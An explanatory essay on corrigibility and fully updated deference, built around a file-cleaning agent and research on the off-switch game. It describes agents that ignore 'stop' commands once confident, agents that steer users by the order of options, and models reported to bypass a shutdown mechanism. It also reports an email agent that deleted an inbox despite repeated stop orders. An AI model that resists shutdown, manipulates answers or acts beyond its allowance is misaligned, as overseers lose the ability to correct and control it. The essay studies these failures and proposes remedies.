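Randomising the order of options stops the agent from controlling the answer of a user who always picks the first one, but it doesn't make that answer more accurate. With the original scores for the shared drive, an agent that trusts such a user averages 0 after the deduction for asking if it always lists A first, -12 if it always lists B first, and -6 if it randomises the order. The agent also has to detect the habit, for instance by asking again with the options reversed.

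A company could also reduce the incentive to steer by having one system write the questions and another do the cleanup. The first system would work without information about which answer would be easier to act on, so it would have no reason to favour A, though it might still influence users by accident. This separation would be harder to arrange when writing a good question requires knowledge of how the work is done.

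Telling users about the incentive is another option, and persuasion research gives it some support. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which a general warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade made the chatbots less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the conversation, that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues in the study, while a plain label had little effect.

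The equivalent for a file-cleaning agent would be a note such as "I will finish sooner if you choose duplicates." A developer can write that note only after finding the incentive, so it does not address influence that nobody has noticed. A distracted user might also skip the note.

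## When the agent stops asking

The shared-drive agent asks questions until it is about 97% sure of a goal, then acts. The user can still object, but an agent that asks only because it is uncertain treats an objection, like an answer, as one more piece of evidence about what the user wants, so enough earlier evidence can outweigh the objection.

Yudkowsky calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. The agent defers to the user, meaning it lets the user decide, while it expects to learn more from them. Once it has learned all it expects to, it no longer has a reason to defer.

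1. The agent aims to do what the user wants, and treats everything the user says, including "stop", as evidence of what that is.
2. At some point the agent has used up the available evidence, or expects that getting more would not be worth the effort.
3. From then on it acts on its best guess. An objection changes what it does only by changing that guess.
4. The guess may be wrong because the true goal was never a candidate, or because the agent misjudged how the user's words relate to their wishes. The agent then misreads further objections in the same way, and they may never correct it.

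None of this matters if the agent has guessed the user's goal correctly. A user who wants the duplicates deleted, but says "stop" after misreading a progress message, is better off if the agent carries on. But an agent that has guessed wrong behaves in exactly the same way.

### Two agents that hear "stop"

Here is an illustration with assumed numbers. The agent has started deleting duplicates when the user writes "stop". It assumes that such messages are right 90% of the time, so a user who wants the unused files deleted (goal B) would send one with probability 0.9, and a user who wants the duplicates deleted (goal A) with probability 0.1. Halting is worth 0. If the agent's confidence in A was 0.70, it falls to

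0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.206

and continuing is worth 0.206 × 10 + 0.794 × (-20), or about -13.8. The agent halts.

A second agent's confidence also began at 0.70 but rose to 0.978 because the agent trusted a careless reply from a user who always picks the first option.

| Confidence in A before "stop" | Confidence after "stop" | Worth of continuing, by the agent's reckoning | What it does |
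|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (justified) | 0.21 | -13.8 | Halts |
| 0.978 (false) | 0.83 | 4.9 | Carries on |

The careless reply contained no information, so continuing is really worth -13.8 in the second case too. With these numbers, the agent ignores a single "stop" whenever its confidence is above 18/19, or about 95%. It doesn't stop asking until its confidence reaches 97%, so any agent that has finished asking will also ignore the first "stop".

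A second "stop" would halt this agent, provided it treated the message as new evidence and not as a repeat of the same mistake. An agent that put its chance of being wrong at one in a million would need six messages, and one that was certain it was right would continue no matter how many it received.

The table allows the agent only two choices. If it could also ask again, it would, because at a confidence of 0.83 another question is worth about 5. But the same user would pick the first option again, the agent's confidence would rise to 0.99, and it would go back to deleting duplicates. The first agent isn't entirely safe either. After the "stop" it thinks B is 79% likely, so if it can't ask and is free to change plans, it would start deleting the unused files, which it values at 3.8, instead of halting, which it values at 0.

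### Why uncertainty was supposed to help

The idea that uncertainty makes an agent easier to stop comes from work on *assistance games*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but only the person knows what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person switch it off. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by letting the person decide, and it gains if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

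People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the incentive for a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s - |μ| × c

Here s measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan as its value rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² and the first term shrink towards zero, leaving only a reason not to wait. Sometimes that is the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

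Even a small chance of a misleading reply can remove an agent's incentive to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between -10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's reply is always true, there is a 90% chance that she approves the booking, and its average value when she does is 45, so letting her decide is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her reply is misleading with probability ε, letting her decide is worth 40.5 - 41ε, so the robot does better to book without her approval once ε is above about 1.2%.

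Neth points out that this robot still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, because it can listen and then book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected result therefore gives the agent a reason to listen without giving it any reason to do what it is told.

The off-switch model also leaves out other ways of learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. On the shared drive, suppose the agent could ignore "stop", lose 1 point by searching the user's old messages until it was sure of the goal, and then do the right cleanup. It would value this plan at 9, well above the value of halting. An agent that foresees this option has a reason to resist a "stop" while it is still uncertain.

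### What the argument does and does not show

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander relays a debate on this between Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped write the off-switch paper. Alexander gives his own example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans tell it to shut down, reasoning that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them what the colour is, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

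Russell answers that an AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. An AI that starts with a broad range of possibilities will act cautiously and ask permission while it can still learn. Even if that range left out the true goal, people would probably still do far better than they could unaided if it included a goal close enough to give them 99.9% of the possible value.

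Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, as soon as it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting. He also thinks any learning rule we now know how to write down would settle on something far from what people value. Alexander doesn't take a side, but thinks the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

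The legal-hold case bears on Russell's point about near misses. "Delete the duplicates" and "delete the duplicates except those under legal hold" may differ on only a handful of files out of thousands, but in the earlier example, confusing them turned a gain of 10 into a loss of 90. A goal worded almost like the right one can therefore achieve far less than 99.9% of its value.

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, has argued that fully updated deference is a weak objection to goal uncertainty. Suppose the AI gives the true goal some probability and still concludes that a shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, they shouldn't want the shutdown. Otherwise, its mistake comes from a bad starting list of possible goals or from bad reasoning, either of which would cause trouble for almost any approach to alignment. He doesn't claim that goal uncertainty will work, since keeping an AI's beliefs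 accurate may reduce its performance so much that developers don't do it.

This seems right about where the fault lies, but it gives up the protection against those errors that many people wanted from a shutdown command. Greater intelligence won't necessarily remove the errors either. What counts as a mistake about the goal depends partly on the learning rule the designers chose, so a very capable system might have made no mistakes by its own standard.

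Christiano's reading falls between the two. He thinks the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't let designers avoid the hard problem, because they still need a way of learning people's goals that gives the right result once the AI has the evidence. Many researchers had hoped that a correctable AI would spare them from solving this problem. He adds that people could still be optimistic if they think this limit is a long way off, or that research on human preferences can keep pace with AI.

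An agent that asks clarifying questions soon reaches the limit. The second agent in the illustration stopped asking after one reply, though it was far from having all the evidence, because another question was worth less than 1 point.

### Obedience under a wrong model

How much an agent should obey depends on how good its model of the user is. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested this in simulations. In each round, a person ordered a robot to take one of ten actions, usually but not always choosing well. The robot used the orders to estimate how much the person valued each of ten features, then took the action that looked best.

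With the right features, the robot earned more reward than one that followed every order. It also obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. This result assumes that the robot can represent the person's true preferences, so that its estimates converge on them.

When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that simply obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to users should therefore include too many features rather than too few. For a file-cleaning agent, that means recording legal holds and connected programs even if they seem unlikely to matter. However, this doesn't help with features the designer has never thought of.

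*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent's reward function is correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or -50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One time in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the agent sees the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

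The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. That choice causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No game scores more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Adding a shutdown command after the first step doesn't help if the agent decides whether to follow it, because the faulty agent ignores that command too. If the programmers make the agent shut down on command regardless of its beliefs, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

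Carey chose the error and its frequency, so the example is not evidence of how often real systems would fail this way. It does show that uncertainty protects against a design error only if the agent is uncertain about the particular thing its designers got wrong.

### Never becoming certain

One remedy is to cap the agent's confidence, say at 94%. With the numbers above, a single "stop" would then always keep it from deleting duplicates. But a question would always be worth at least 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 points, more than the 1 point that asking subtracts, so the agent would keep asking "A or B?" forever. The developer would have to limit the number of questions separately.

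The right cap also depends on how much the agent trusts the user. If the agent thought "stop" was right only 80% of the time, it would ignore the message at any confidence above 89%, so a cap of 94% would be too high. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot in their model is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. As its uncertainty rises beyond that, its value to the person falls, and it falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

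Some uncertainty seems necessary. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove, for two models of human error, that a robot learning from an imperfect human stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. But representing uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will, because capping the probability of goal A at 94% leaves 6% for goal B and nothing for a goal that isn't on the list.

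### Reopening a settled question

A developer can also give the agent rules for when to reopen a settled question. The simplest rule depends on time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the user switches from one goal to the other. An agent that is certain of the goal today should see a 2.9% chance that it has the wrong goal after three months, and a 3.9% chance after four. Asking becomes worthwhile at 3.3%, so the agent should ask again in the fourth month.

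A change in the stakes can have the same effect immediately. If the company turns off the backup that keeps deleted files for a month, a question that was worth 0.6 is now worth 9, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the user. An agent that monitors only its confidence will miss this increase.

An objection should also reopen the question, and the agent needs to halt while it reconsiders. It could then recalculate its confidence without the answer that the objection calls into doubt. For the agent misled by the careless reply, this returns its confidence to 0.70 before it counts the "stop" as evidence, and continuing is again worth -13.8. This requires a record of which answers the agent's confidence depends on. The rule doesn't help if the 0.70 was itself badly wrong.

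Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is wrong. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot with an adequate model nearly always would have. If the robot would have disobeyed too many of the orders, it keeps obeying instead of trusting its estimates. In simulations, this improved results when the robot's model was missing features and didn't worsen them when it wasn't. An agent could repeat the test after each change in its work.

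Carey found that an agent can predict the user perfectly and still do the wrong thing if it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. For example, a file-cleaning agent might treat archiving a file and deleting it as the same action, "remove". It watches the user archive 50 files, predicts "remove" every time, passes a test of its predictions, and then deletes the next 50 files.

### A duty to stop

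The remaining remedy is to have the agent stop when told to, whatever it believes about the goal. In ordinary decision theory, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. The agent first checks which options comply and considers the task only when choosing among those, so it stops however much it values continuing.

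Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five considerations: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference. In the one-step version, Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for the human's decision, and that small errors in learning the five scores lead to only a small chance of failure. Waiting before every action would bring back the prompts that users tend to approve without much thought, so a practical agent would probably have to work without approval and still halt on command.

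*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. Unlike the off-switch result, this method doesn't require an agent that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which is itself hard to achieve.

A rule written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker than any of these. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority.

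An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent connected to her email to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails without asking, and she described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly told it to stop and had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. She said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. That explains why it didn't ask first, but not why it ignored her later messages. Nothing suggests that it had weighed those messages against a confident guess about what she wanted.

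A control outside the agent worked for Yue. Carey similarly argues for a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system, simple enough for programmers to verify even if everything else contains mistakes. The agent must also have no incentive to bypass it. In one version of his example, the faulty agent takes a route on which the shutdown command is never available, and the human again loses on average. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown creates other problems, since a large reward leads even a working agent to shut down instead of doing its job. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more generally that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

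Obedience also needs a user who gives the order in time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent does people no harm on average if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever someone tells it to.
- It keeps the human *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing looks worse than stopping.
- It is *cautious*, so that shutting it down never leaves people worse off than a neutral baseline.

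They contrast this with an agent that works out for itself when to shut down. That agent can do just as well as long as its inferences are right, but it may disobey a person who has changed their mind and now simply wants to be obeyed.

A developer can build the first condition into a file-cleaning agent without knowing what the user wants. The third is manageable if the agent works in small, reversible batches, so that stopping halfway doesn't leave the drive in a mess. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance is harder, because it is defined by what is good for the user, which the agent may have wrong. Clarifying questions might even reduce vigilance if users who have answered them check the work less closely, as people did in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and so fail to stop the agent before it deletes the files.
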